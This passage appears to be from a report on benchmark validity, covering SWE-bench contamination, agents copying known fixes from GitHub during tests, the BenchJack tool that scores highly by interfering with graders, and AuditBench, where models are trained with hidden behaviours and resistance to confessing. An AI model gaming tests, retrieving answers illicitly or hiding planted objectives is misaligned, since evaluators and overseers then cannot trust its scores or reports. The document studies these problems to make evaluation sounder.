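OpenAI's auditors examined 138 of the 500 items, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these items. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation, as with `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for features the issue didn't request. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

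One item is based on a single change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three separate bugs in one function. The item's text describes only the third bug, but its tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked items that a strong model found hard, and faulty items are bound to be common among those. They found about 82 faulty items, or 16.4% of the 500. That is a minimum, since they didn't look at the other 362. Three experts had approved every item in 2024, so careful reading is evidently not enough to spot this kind of fault. Epoch AI once judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low, but its current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it "Flawed".

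In most of the cases so far, the designers' knowledge of the answer made the test easier, but in SWE-bench Verified it made the test harder. Whoever wrote the tests wrote them to check one particular solution. This was reasonable at the time, since the tests only had to protect one project from future mistakes, and nobody expected them to grade hundreds of independent attempts.

Narrow tests also increase how much contamination can inflate a score. Suppose two models have equal programming ability and can each solve 90% of the 418 items outside the faulty group. The first was not trained on any of the fixes and fails all 82 faulty items, so it scores about 75%. The second has memorized enough about the original fixes to meet the hidden requirements and also solves 90% of the faulty items, so it scores 90%. The 15-point difference comes entirely from memorization.

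If the 82 faulty items can't be passed honestly, the highest honest score is 83.6%. According to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 475 of 500 items, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. It seems to have remembered some solutions, but it may have guessed others. OpenAI describes the faulty items as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be passable by a model that knows a project's naming habits and guesses well.

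In one case, the information clearly came from the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that this option was probably added around version 4.1. A developer fixing the bug at the time couldn't have known that, because the option didn't exist yet.

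### Getting a model to recite the fix

OpenAI then looked for contamination systematically, using GPT-5 to question three other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 received the ID, description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details that its questions hadn't supplied. It could change its approach after each reply and could write the opening words of the model's next answer. A judge model rated how much each reply gave away, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked too much itself. OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions.

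The printed examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the solution. GPT-5.2 received an item number and a fragment saying that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file and function and wrote the exact check that the developer had added. The fragment nearly states the fix, and a programmer who knew Django could have written most of it. But GPT-5.2 also checked for a missing password, as the developer had, which is suspicious because the fragment doesn't mention passwords.

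Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. This shows that the model had memorized part of Astropy, but it is less damaging than it looks because any agent attempting the item would receive the same lines in its copy of the project. The lines were in the library before the fix, which deleted them, and the question already described the issue as stopping what they do.

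The strongest example is from Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 gave it only the item number and asked for the issue and the fix. Gemini wrote out both, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change, details that can't be worked out from an item number.

Reciting a fix proves that the model's training data contained it or something very close to it, but not that anyone trained the model on the benchmark, because every later version of Django also contains the fix. It also doesn't prove that the model needed to have memorized the fix, since it may have been able to work out a two-character change anyway. OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated items, so its probes can't be used to estimate how much the scores are inflated. A failed probe proves even less, because a model that can't recite the diagram tool's fix might still have memorized that the project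 has a function called `get_annotation`, which is all it needs to avoid failing the narrow test.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the items that models appeared to recall. They gave each model an item's number and a small part of its description, then revealed more in stages, while human experts watched for correct details that the model hadn't yet been given. Every model showed some sign of recall on more than 65% of the items, and recalled the fix or tests in concrete detail on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of contamination, because the 65% figure includes cases where the model only named the right file, which someone familiar with the project could often guess from the description.

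### Disguising the project

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, had already argued that models were partly remembering instead of reasoning. To measure how much familiarity raised scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects and reran the same items. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions throughout the project, reordered the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the original names so that the original tests still worked.

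| Model | Original | Disguised | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its score fell the most. Most of the drop came from renaming, which on its own lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most two.

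A function that handles database queries is harder to understand if its name is about ledgers, even for a programmer who has never seen the project. Chen and colleagues tested for this effect by disguising 110 items posted after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model scored 17.27% with and without the disguise, so the new names didn't seem to make the items harder to solve.

This is the right control, but it is small, since a score of 17.27% is only 19 solved items. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes under the disguise on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would be fewer than five items. Chen and colleagues ran the control on only one model, so it can't rule out that the names explain part of the loss.

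It also isn't clear that all of the lost points were inflated. On one Django item, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the disguise, and submitted the same fix both times. The disguise kept the agent from using its familiarity with Django's code layout, which is useful to anyone who wants help with Django. Such familiarity is fair if the claim is that a model can repair well-known open-source projects, but the disguised score is the better guide for a company with private code.

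GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% on the new items. This gap suggests a much larger effect, but the two sets contain different problems, and the new ones may be harder.

### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects, with longer changes and more detailed instructions. In OpenAI's probes, SWE-Bench Pro had shown less contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI soon audited SWE-Bench Pro too, after its top scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

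Dan and colleagues, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI, later repaired the benchmark. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. In 223 of those tasks, they changed only grading files, for instance to stop the grader from running thousands of unrelated tests. The other 257 make up 35% of the benchmark, close to the 34% that OpenAI's human reviewers had marked as broken.

Their count also gives some idea of which way the faults push scores:

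| Main fault | Usual effect | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | Rejects correct work | 141 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Rejects correct work | 15 |
| Grading setup is faulty | Rejects correct work | 247 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | Makes the task easier | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Accepts incomplete work | 34 |
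| Other | Varies | 21 |

Even excluding the setup faults, 156 tasks could reject correct work, while only 56 were too easy to pass. It is uncertain which problem is more common, though, because the fault OpenAI's reviewers chose most often was incomplete tests, for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, failing four. Part of the gain was clearly legitimate. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac, and the tests required the name "Sample", although "Sample.app" fit a reasonable reading of the instruction. No model had solved the task before the instruction was revised to leave off the ".app" ending, but all five systems in the comparison solved it afterward.

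Dan and colleagues kept the hidden tests almost unchanged and usually fixed a narrow test by adding the missing value, name or order to the instruction. The tests then stop rejecting correct work, but the solver receives a pre-curated feature, a detail that somebody took from the known solution. To check each repair, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task wrote a solution from the new text alone. This check shows that an instruction has enough detail, but one with too much would also pass. The repairs also can't remove memorization, since the public fixes are older than the models.

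Agents could also look up the fixes. Dan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Jain, whose company Cursor makes coding agents, used an AI auditor to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor flagged 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. When Jain removed the stored history and restricted web access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

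If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from looking up the answer, those tasks account for about 55 points of its score, yet it lost only 14 when it had no access to the answers. It could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without help. The 237 out of 351 give a similar figure, about two thirds. Counting how often a model copies therefore overstates how much copying adds to its score, and the better measure is to run the model again without access to the answers. The effect also depends on the model, as the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

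An agent may search for a fix because something in the test reveals that one exists. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq but failed because the test machine had a newer version with the bug already fixed. The agent inferred that a fix existed and began searching for it. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* closed some of these loopholes before testing models, and warns that stronger models may find others.

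### Publishing the audit with the score

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that publishers follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the designers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, publishers would also report a score for that part.

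OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro with a note about evidence of memorization, and Anthropic did much the same for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra objects that both companies still report the scores. OpenAI also did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. If it had listed the 82 faulty tasks, anyone with a model's results could have recalculated the model's score on the other 418, and the 95.0% would now be easier to interpret.

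The main difficulty is that an audit trail is also a source of leakage. A public list of the names that hidden tests require would probably end up in training data, and later models would pass the narrow tests because they had read the list. Auditors also disagree. OpenAI's AI-assisted review of SWE-Bench Pro found 200 broken tasks, while its human reviewers found 249. Neither problem justifies publishing the score alone. Ganhotra would also apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks, whose secrecy limits leakage but prevents outsiders from checking them.

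### Asking whether a maintainer would accept the change

Even sound tests check only some of a project's requirements for a change. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, paid maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these changes.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change (add it to the project). Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say in *Introducing FrontierCode* that correct code is now the minimum. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers. The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether the code is clean and follows the project's conventions.

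This is closer to what people usually want a coding score to measure. The older problems remain, though. The issues still come from real open-source projects, so models may have trained on the solutions, and a maintainer who writes criteria with one solution in mind can reject correct work just as a test can. Scores do have much more room to rise. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified but 29.3% on Diamond, a part of FrontierCode, though the issues there may also be harder.

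## How to find out whether a test gives its answer away

It is best to run the cheap checks first. If a program that does nothing gets a high score, there is no point in spending weeks writing new test items. The table gives a workable order:

| Step | Warning sign | Cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim | The claim names an ability that the items don't require | An hour or so | Whether the system has the ability |
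| 2. List every input, who chose it and what they knew | Someone chose or computed an input knowing the answer | A few days, and the designers' cooperation | How much the input raised the score |
| 3. Run a trivial method and a partial-input baseline | Either scores well above chance | A few hours | Whether the tested system used the same shortcut |
| 4. Restore the raw material or add distractors | The score falls sharply | New material for every item | Whether the fall comes from harder selection or just a longer task |
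| 5. Vary the help in steps | One step accounts for most of the rise | A full run at each level | Why that step matters |
| 6. Add matched negatives | The system gives both versions the same answer | Making and checking each pair | Whether a right verdict had a right reason |
| 7. Compare old items with new ones | New items score lower | Hundreds of new items of equal difficulty | Whether the new items are simply harder |
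| 8. Probe for contamination | The model supplies details that nobody gave it | Many conversations, and judges to read them | That a model is clean, or how much memory raised its score |

Most of these steps require the test materials and the ability to rerun the system. Someone who has only a published score can still write down the claim and ask who chose the inputs.

### An invented example

Suppose a company announces that its AI system "discovers scientific laws" because it solved 80 of 100 test items. (This example and its scores are invented.) Each item contains measurements from a different experiment, and the system has to state the law they follow.

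The company's claim implies that the system can start from a laboratory's records, so the target inference includes deciding which quantities matter. It helps to write this down before running anything else, because otherwise the company can later say it meant only the final step.

The next thing to check is the list of inputs. The laboratory, where nobody knew the law, recorded 20 quantities in each experiment and described the apparatus. A member of the test team who did know the law then cut each table to the two quantities in the law and calculated any squares or square roots the law needed. The two columns and the calculated values are therefore pre-curated features.

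When a hint was written can matter as much as who wrote it. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tried three hints on one class of tasks for AI science agents. Two of them detectably changed the models' prediction scores in only one of six comparisons. The researchers wrote only the third after reading records of the models' attempts at the test tasks, and it improved all three models' scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. It also helped on fresh tasks, so they hadn't merely fitted it to the old ones. They could know this only because they had noted where the hint came from and checked.

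### Methods that shouldn't work

A good trivial method obviously lacks the ability being tested. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran a do-nothing agent on the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the records unchanged.

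For the invented test, a suitable trivial method is a program that can only fit straight lines. Suppose it solves 55 of the 100 items because the calculated squares have turned many of the laws into simple proportions. The system's score of 80 is then much less impressive. For the partial-input baseline, suppose the testers give the system the column headings without the measurements, and it states the right law for nine items. Those nine items are a small part of a score of 80 but would be most of a score of 12.

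Predicting these scores beforehand is also useful. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) quotes a review of a draft benchmark whose designers had expected simple baselines to score below 0.6, but the baselines reached the ceiling. The reviewer found that supposedly neutral evidence files contained notes pointing out what was missing from them, which the solver was meant to notice.

### Which help carries the score

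The testers now run the same 100 items at four levels of help:

| What the system receives | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 quantities | 12 | 7 to 20% |
| All 20, and the description of the apparatus | 20 | 13 to 29% |
| The description, and only the two relevant quantities | 64 | 54 to 73% |
| The same, with squares and roots already calculated | 80 | 71 to 87% |

Selecting the two quantities adds 44 points, out of a total rise of 68. That is the step that carries the score.

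The intervals come from a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, this gives (0.139 ± 0.067) / 1.038, or 7 to 20%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson's formula or a Bayesian one for small tests, because the usual textbook approximation can fail badly. For a system that solves none of 100 items, the textbook interval has no width at all, while Wilson's runs from 0 to 3.7%.

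Running a 100-item test ten times produces 1,000 answers, but the test still has only 100 items. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), accounting for repeated trials made the uncertainty intervals for individual models about four times as wide. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

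It is harder to tell whether the description of the apparatus helped. The system attempted the same items both times, so the overlap between the intervals for 12 and 20 doesn't settle the question. If, out of n items, the system solved b only with the description and c only without it, the rise is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. If it gained nine items and lost one, the 95% interval for the rise is 2 to 14 points. If it gained 14 and lost six, the interval is −1 to 17 points, so the description may have had no effect.

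In PhysGym, Chen and colleagues gave models 97 physics problems, each with four levels of information. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 62.9% with everything supplied, 41.2% without the description of the situation, 32.0% when the variables' descriptions were also missing, and 27.8% when even their names were meaningless. The biggest drop came from removing the description of the situation. With that description, a model could in principle derive the law from textbook physics without doing any experiments, so the 62.9% is weak evidence of discovery. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score hardly changed until the variable names were made meaningless, when it fell from 21 problems solved to 12. The information that most affects the score can therefore differ from one model to another. More information didn't always help, since models failed some problems that they had solved with less.

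The order of the steps matters too. In the invented test, calculated squares add 16 points once the system has the right two columns, but they might add nothing to a table of 20 columns. To measure two kinds of help separately, testers need to run the test with neither, with each alone, and with both.

In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran this design in a simulated world where one hidden law explains odd events in five places. They varied whether they told agents the general form of the law and whether they placed related evidence side by side or left it scattered. An agent got credit for a finding only if it had gathered the evidence and stated the conclusion. Telling agents the form of the law added about 1.0 of 18 possible findings, placing related evidence side by side added about 0.5, and doing both added roughly the sum of the two.

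The help would have looked far more powerful if the researchers had scored only conclusions. Agents that were told the form of the law wrote down 2.2 of the three key ideas on average, compared with about 0.5 for the others. But they had collected all the evidence for at least one idea in only 3 of 261 runs, so they were mostly repeating what they had been told.

### Missing answer or harder task

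A score can fall after testers remove some help even if the help didn't contain the answer, because removing it can also make the task longer, noisier or ambiguous. In *MatToolBench* (2026), GPT-5.4's score on one group of materials-science tasks fell from 15% to 0% without the hints. The hints had included an example of how to call a software library, so the model had lost the instructions for its tools. Testers can avoid this by keeping such instructions at every level of help.

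The invented test has the same problem. When the testers restore the other 18 columns, the score falls from 64 to 20. Perhaps the system can't tell which quantities matter, or perhaps it misreads big tables. To separate these explanations, the testers keep all 20 columns and add a 40-word note:

| Note added to the full table | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| When the laboratory last serviced its instruments | 19 |
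| Which two quantities are in the law | 61 |

The note about servicing is the equal-length control, with the same length and position as the real hint but no bearing on the answer. Since it changes the score very little, the 41-point gain must come from the real hint's content. The score of 61 is also close to the 64 that the system scored on short tables, so the size of the table does little harm and the system's weakness is in choosing the quantities.

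If naming the quantities had raised the score only to 25, the long table itself would have been the main obstacle. If the servicing note had raised the score to 45, almost any extra text would have helped, perhaps by making the system spend longer on the problem.

A control can mislead if its filler is the wrong length or the wrong kind. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a study of legal questions, first used irrelevant text that was only a quarter as long as the relevant text, and the researchers had to rebuild it. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of neutral filler, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. A tester who padded the questions only with spaces would have wrongly blamed length for the drop.

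Irrelevant text can also mislead a system. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), accuracy fell by 16 points when models were given worked solutions to unrelated problems. More than half of the wrong answers matched an answer from one of those solutions. Using solutions to the right problem instead had no clear further effect. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) found that irrelevant notes in the usual format made an agent look up more information than it did without notes. A good control therefore contains no answers to copy and nothing that seems to need checking.

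Deleting help causes a further problem if developers trained the system on prompts that always included it, because the system has never seen a prompt without it. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) kept the prompt's layout and total length and shuffled the content between slots. This keeps the layout familiar, but it makes the prompt wrong as well as unhelpful, which could lower the score further.

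The restored columns also need to be chosen carefully. In *MUDDLE* (2026), documents on the same topic as the question lowered GPT-5-mini's score more than random documents of the same length, which had almost no effect. The difference was small, but it suggests that adding the colour of the laboratory's walls to a pendulum table wouldn't test selection very well. The weight of the bob would be a better distractor, because a scientist might reasonably expect it to matter.

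A table of 20 quantities may contain a second genuine law, which a grader with one stored answer would mark wrong. To check for this ambiguity, testers can have an expert read a sample of the failures and give credit for any true law. They can also confirm that the hardest version is solvable. In every version of their world, Li and colleagues' script collected the necessary readings in 39 actions. That proves the limit of 200 actions was enough to collect the evidence, although the script's author knew where to look.

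### Shuffled tables, new items and a new headline

The matched negatives are the same tables with one column shuffled. If the system still reports a law for 40 of the 100 shuffled tables, a scientist who uses it will need another way to tell real laws from false ones.

Comparing old items with new ones takes more items than people tend to expect. Suppose the system's true success rate is 85% on published items and 75% on new ones. The testers would need about 250 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, and with 50 of each they would usually miss it.

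The same comparison can reveal overfitting within a single task. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents long engineering tasks and scored their finished work on both the cases the agents could test against and hidden ones. On average, the models scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases. Part of this gap is legitimate, because the designers deliberately made some hidden cases different to test whether solutions would transfer.

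Contamination probes come last because they are slow. On the invented test, the obvious laws to probe first are the nine that the system stated from the headings alone.

The company can now replace "discovers scientific laws" with something like this:

> The system found the law in 80 of 100 experiments (95% interval 71 to 87%) when it was given the two relevant quantities, with any squares or roots already calculated. When it was given the full record of 20 quantities, it found the law in 12 (7 to 20%), and it may have remembered some of those.

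A scientist who already knows which two quantities to relate would care most about the 64. Finding the relationship between two given quantities is a useful ability, and the company could advertise it honestly.

### Designers who attack their own tests

Designers can run most of these checks before releasing a test. For tests with images or video, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, suggest a stronger version of the partial-input baseline, in which the designer cross-validates a text-only model on the test's own questions and answers.

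On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, training raised a small model's score by 17.9 points even though the model couldn't see the video. It could learn, for example, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2". On CV-Bench, another visual test, the gain was 13.1 points. On MMMU, which requires more specialist knowledge, training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images. Training mainly finds patterns peculiar to the test, so designers also need to measure how well a model without that training does when it can't see the images or video.

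The attack took 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. Its result is only a lower bound, because a better model might find more patterns. Brown and colleagues then used rules based on the patterns to remove 54% of the questions. For one model that had trained on similar questions, the advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. This comparison matters because making a test smaller can change scores for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

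Tests for agents can also have faults in the grading software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an AI tool that looks for ways to score well without doing the tasks. It reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. Some flaws let an agent reach the answers during the test, and others let it interfere with its own grading. This is strong evidence that scores on these benchmarks could be false, but it doesn't show how many published scores are.

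Repaired benchmarks need to be tested against new attacks. After one round of fixes, almost all the original attacks failed, but when BenchJack tried again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the rate below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. The others had deeper problems that small fixes couldn't remove, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place. Even a rate of zero only means that BenchJack found no more working attacks.

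Before releasing their tasks, Cole and colleagues tested whether agents could cheat on them. They told agents to maximise their scores without doing the engineering, and sometimes showed them the grading code. When they audited the final evaluation, they found cheating that affected the scores of only eight of 2,912 attempts.

They also rejected tasks on which a leading agent already did well, and they acknowledge that this is partly why scores on OWE-Bench are low. Removing loopholes makes a score more accurate, but removing easy tasks lowers it whatever the system's ability. The best model's 54.6% therefore measures performance on an unusually hard set of tasks, not on engineering work in general.

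### Checklists for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues drew on their experience to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent solved the task. The third part covers reporting, including statistical significance and comparison with trivial agents. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

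The errors lowered some scores and raised others. In one section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, websites had changed since the designers wrote the tasks, so the test underestimated a leading agent by 28 points. In CVE-Bench, a security test, the checklist helped remove an overestimate of 33 points. Agents in trial runs had passed one type of task suspiciously often, which was one clue to the problem.

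Wang and colleagues' Agent-Eval Checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions and focuses on security, including whether an agent can reach the grader or the stored answers. In the last group of questions, they ask designers to attack the test before releasing it. Bean and colleagues' checklist is broader and starts with defining the ability being tested. They also advise designers to separately test side skills such as following a format.

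These lists are better at catching ways an agent can get the answers illicitly than at catching help the designer has given it. Zhu and colleagues' detailed task checks cover tool versions, leftover files, access to the answers and whether the setup is correct, but not who selected the inputs or what that person knew. A test that used the invented company's two-column tables could pass them all.

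Designers also tend to fill in checklists themselves. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, applied Zhu and colleagues' list to itself and reported that its main gap was having no comparison with human researchers. But pilot runs on unprepared code, rather than the checklist, had exposed the shortcuts that the benchmark's rules now block.

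## How far the criticism reaches tests written by people who know the answers

In each of the seven cases examined so far, somebody had the answer before the system started:

| Case | What the system got | Who knew the answer | Step it removed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | The relevant columns, sometimes already converted to sines | The program's makers | Choosing the variables | Critics compared the tables with historical records |
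| Analogy tests | Descriptions in a shared vocabulary, or pictures typed as digits | The people who coded the situations and puzzles | Working out what is in the scene | Models did much worse on pictures of the same puzzles |
| Prediction studies | Features that contained the outcome | The researchers, who had the whole dataset | Predicting from earlier information | Scores fell when others corrected the data |
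| Partial-input questions | Clues in the hypothesis or the options | The people and models that wrote the items | Relating the parts of the question | Models scored well with a part missing |
| Co-Scientist | A question, an introduction and earlier papers | Penadés's group | Finding the relevant facts | Interviews and news reports described the input |
| FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws | The faulty function | Fort | Searching the program | Models failed on whole files, and flagged repaired code |
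| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes the models had seen in training | The developers who made the fixes | Working out the fix | Models recited fixes and unstated details |

The choice of inputs was only one way the answer got in. BACON's makers and Fort chose theirs, but in the civil war studies a program that filled in missing values copied the outcome into the other columns. In SWE-bench Verified, the people who wrote the hidden tests knew the fix, though those who reported the bugs usually didn't.

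### Where the designer's knowledge gets in

The 1992 critics of BACON complained that the program's tables were prepared with hindsight. This complaint can be extended to every test with a known answer, on the grounds that people who know the answer can't help shaping the question around it, so no such test can measure discovery.

SWE-bench is a counterexample to the first half of that claim. Users usually report a bug before anyone has fixed it, and the agent gets the whole project rather than just the file that needs changing. Nobody has shaped the task around the fix, even though the fix exists by the time the agent is tested.

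A weaker claim still holds, that knowledge of the answer can get into a test through the choice of task, wording, inputs and grading, and probably will unless the designers take steps to keep it out.

The wording and the inputs are the easiest to protect from the designers' knowledge of the answer. Designers can use text written before the answer existed, or have the material prepared by someone who doesn't know the answer. Penadés's group could have given Co-Scientist an introduction drafted while they still thought the explanation lay in the receiving bacteria, and asked a colleague outside the group to pick the references. For a table of measurements, designers can provide every column in the notebook.

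Choosing the task blindly is harder. Penadés could tell that cf-PICIs would make a good test only because he already knew how the published facts fitted together. A rule fixed in advance would remove this choice. For example, a laboratory could agree to test a system on every question its researchers answer in the coming year. But any known-answer test leaves out the problems nobody has solved, so its scores will tend to overstate how well a system would do on a field's current problems.

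The grading can't be blind in the same way, because it has to separate right answers from wrong ones. But it can check what an answer does instead of how closely it resembles the stored one. CyberGym-E2E, for example, accepts any flaw that an agent can demonstrate and repair.

### Three replies from designers

Designers can fairly reply that they need an answer key. First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors already had the solutions, illustrates its value. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the attempts the company posted in February. OpenAI at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. It still considered at least five of the ten proofs very likely to be correct.

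The test writers' knowledge of the answers needn't have helped the models. A precisely stated problem can reveal little more than that somebody has solved it. If the writers would have worded a question the same way without knowing the answer, their knowledge is a weak reason to distrust the test. The more obvious source of help was OpenAI's staff, who interacted with the models by hand along the way and later published examples of the kinds of prompts they had used.

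Another reply is that real users also supply curated inputs. A biologist who wants help will pick out the relevant papers, and a programmer will point to the file that looks wrong. This is a good reason not to count every selected input as leakage. But users don't know the answer when they choose inputs, so they sometimes choose the wrong ones. In the invented test of law-finding, the system solved 64 of 100 items when the test always gave it the apparatus description and the two relevant quantities. If a scientist using the system picks the right pair only half the time, they will find only about 32 laws together.

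Test designers also point out that human participants get the same help as the models. That makes a comparison fair only if it helps both about equally. The digit version of Raven's puzzles didn't, because it removed a step that GPT-3 couldn't do and that takes people almost no effort.

### Answers that designers plant

Some designers go further and create the answer themselves. In an alignment audit, investigators check a model for hidden, unwanted behaviour. Nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's bad behaviours, so nobody can say what share an audit found. Researchers therefore train a behaviour into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train the model.

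Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat the exercise as often as needed. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of a language model, making 56 targets. The behaviours included flattering the user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned a target, made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

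The investigator's success depended heavily on its tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many document openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The worst tool lowered the rate to 22.3%. It altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

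The way the designers had hidden the behaviour mattered at least as much. Half of the targets had learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and the other half from sample conversations demonstrating it. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of target, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest kind, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. With the document-continuing tool, the investigator found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group, but no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points in the hardest. So a tool can do well because it suits the way the designers hid the behaviour, and real faults don't come from a designer. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge by themselves.

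One of the researchers' successes needs extra caution. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts helped the investigator detect a target's scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. But the researchers had developed their tools on 12 targets, including one with the same behaviour and training, so they could have unintentionally tuned the tool to it.

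The investigator also knew there was something to find, which someone auditing a real model doesn't know. A matched negative would be an unaltered model, for which the correct report is that nobody planted anything. A useful partial-input baseline would be to have an investigator make ten guesses without speaking to the target, since flattery and self-promotion are among the first faults anyone would think of.

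### What a ranking can bear

There is one more reply, that a fixed amount of help does no harm if the aim is only to rank models, because they all get it. This works when the models that are good at the remaining step are also good at the one the designers removed. It can fail badly when they aren't. Suppose that a task consists of choosing the right variables and then finding the law, and that two invented models have these success rates:

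| Model | Chooses the right variables | Finds the law, given the variables | Whole task | Test that supplies the variables |
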